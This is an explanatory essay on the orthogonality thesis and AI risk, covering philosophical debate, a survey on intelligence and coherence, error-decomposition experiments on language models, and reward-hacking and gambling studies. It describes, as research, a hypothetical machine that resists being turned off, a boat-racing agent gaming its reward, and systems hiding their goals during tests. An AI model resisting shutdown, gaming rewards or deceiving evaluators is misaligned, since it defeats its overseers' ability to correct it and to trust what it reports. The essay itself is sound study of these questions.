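The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say a superintelligent machine would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, but when they say intelligence can serve any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

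Someone with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. If the machine can work out that being turned off would stop it from winning, they see no reason why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning.

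Häggström replies that the machine could consider this idea, but if it cares only about winning at Go, "more important" just means "leads to more wins" to it. The idea would be false by that standard, and the machine's intelligence would help it see this. Dung similarly argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their conclusions.

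Dung also considers why people change their final goals if a superintelligence would not. One possible answer is that people's truly final goals are basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which they never revise. Another is that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI but not in people. The second answer seems better, since many goals that people revise, such as a religious vocation, do not seem to be just ways of getting food or air. But if it is right, we could learn very little about machines from a link between intelligence and goals in humans.

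People revise their goals, but this gives Müller and Cannon's argument only limited support. Knowing whether more intelligent people revise their goals more often, or more wisely, would help predict what a superintelligence would do. Stanovich's research suggests that any such tendency is mild.

Moral realists also object that a superintelligence should be able to discover moral truths, if there are any. If sincerely judging that an act is right always gives a person some motive to do it, the superintelligence would then have a motive to act morally. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent leaned towards the view that moral judgement brings motivation.

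Dung replies that philosophers who hold the second view already say that people who talk fluently about right and wrong without caring about it are not making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

Human cases cannot settle the dispute over the orthogonality thesis, because nobody has observed a highly intelligent being without cravings. A father who spends the rent on alcohol, knowing it is wrong, seems to show that moral knowledge is not enough to make someone act well. But a moral realist can reply that his craving overpowered his judgement, and that a machine might have no cravings.

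The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more testable suggestion. According to Dung, Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other facts depend on each other, and he cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, highly capable AI systems would tend to pick up some moral sensitivity as they learned. That would refute the no-tendency claim, though there could still be exceptions.

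### Competition between AI systems

Competition might also favour some goals over others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maker could exist but argues that it would be unlikely to last. Such a machine would have to keep relating everything it learned about physics to paperclips, and reject any self-improvement that might change its goal. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither limitation, so it should win in the long run. The essay does not suggest that the winner would be kind to humans.

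It offers human history as weak evidence. People evolved an urge to explore the next valley, and some of their descendants now map faint radiation from the early universe. The research on autism fits this loosely, but an interest in bus timetables can be as narrow as an interest in spinning wheels.

The argument has two weaknesses. A machine that makes paperclips has good reason to study physics and gather power because both help it make more paperclips, so a rival that values them for their own sake may have only a small advantage. Competition may also end before that advantage matters. The essay accepts that a machine with a simple goal might need to win only once if it could then prevent rivals from appearing, but argues that staying in control would be very difficult.

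### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Many arguments about dangerous AI depend on the assumption that a superintelligence would be coherent, meaning that its behaviour would consistently serve its goals. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth yet often undermine themselves. To test the assumption, he recruited 14 people he knew with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

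The more intelligent entities tended to come out as less coherent. This was true among living creatures, organisations and AI models.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and lists several reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed sharply about coherence. They may also have judged intelligent creatures to be incoherent because the creatures' plans were too hard for the raters to follow. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people fail to understand. The list of humans was also limited because its writer did not want to name anyone as unusually stupid.

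Another problem, which a commenter discussing later work points out, is that the instructions for ranking coherence combined two ideas, how well a single goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A single goal explains the behaviour of a man who does little but seek and use heroin better than that of a lawyer who has a family, a garden and a string quartet, but the man probably undermines himself more. The addiction records suggest that more intelligent people undermine themselves less, at least in this respect, so the survey's result may mostly reflect the greater variety of things that intelligent creatures do.

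Incoherence would not make a powerful agent harmless either. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 80 per cent of its 10 units of ability has an effectiveness of 8, while one that applies 30 per cent of 100 units has an effectiveness of 30. One critic, replying to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum version of his essay, objects that his argument seems to imply that stronger agents cannot harm weaker ones. Humans have wiped out many species that the raters would probably have called more coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that asking how much a system influences its surroundings would be more useful.

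### Experiments on the errors of AI models

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models each task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance comes from making different mistakes. For example, a man who means to go to the gym after work but goes to the pub every evening shows bias. If he goes to the pub on Monday, falls asleep on Tuesday and sees a film on Wednesday, he shows mostly variance. Compulsive pursuit would normally show up as bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

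The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, partly because harder tasks take longer. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task.

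Model size had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models became larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

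Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary of the research, Anthropic compares such failures to the inconsistent way humans often fail.

Their measure can be misleading because a model can score high on it while making few errors. Suppose the task is to repair a program so that it passes one test. A model that succeeds half the time has an error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A model that succeeds nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second model counts as more incoherent even though it is much more reliable. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same objection with different numbers.

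In replies to that post, members of the research team agreed that they had measured only one kind of coherence and that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. They stood by their finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks.

The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when an AI system has the wrong goal. The researchers believe the training objectives suited the tasks they chose, and they warn that bias could dominate when an objective is badly specified. They also argue that a system's secret pursuit of its own goal would show up as bias, but such a system might behave well in tests and pursue its goal only later. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested, and AI companies are working hard to make models reliable on long tasks.

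### Rewards and slot machines

Game-playing systems show more directly what can happen when an objective is wrong. Programmers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets better at whatever earns it a reward. In 2016, OpenAI described a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but earned its rewards for scoring points. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

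Dung argues that cases like this support the orthogonality thesis, because programmers can use the same methods to train a system to pursue almost any reward. This is better evidence for the possibility claim than human addiction is, since a programmer can change the reward and leave everything else the same. But a system that plays one game is not generally intelligent, and Dung leaves open whether training on any reward could also produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

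In a 2025 experiment, South Korean researchers tested four commercial language models on gambling, which looks more like human compulsion. The models played a simulated slot machine that paid back an average of $9 for every $10 bet. Each started with $100 and could stop at any time. The models rarely went bankrupt when every bet was $10. When they could choose how much to bet, they went bankrupt much more often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so nearly half the time. Some of the models' explanations resembled those of human gamblers, such as trying to win back losses.

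The experiment does not show that the models had anything like a craving. A player who can bet everything on one spin can go bankrupt immediately, whatever the reason for the bet. The models may also have been imitating people, since they were trained on human writing that includes many stories about gamblers. Prompts that told them to set a target or maximise their winnings made bankruptcy more common, which suggests that some of them were following instructions badly rather than acting on a drive. The experiment also tested too few models to show whether more capable ones gamble less.
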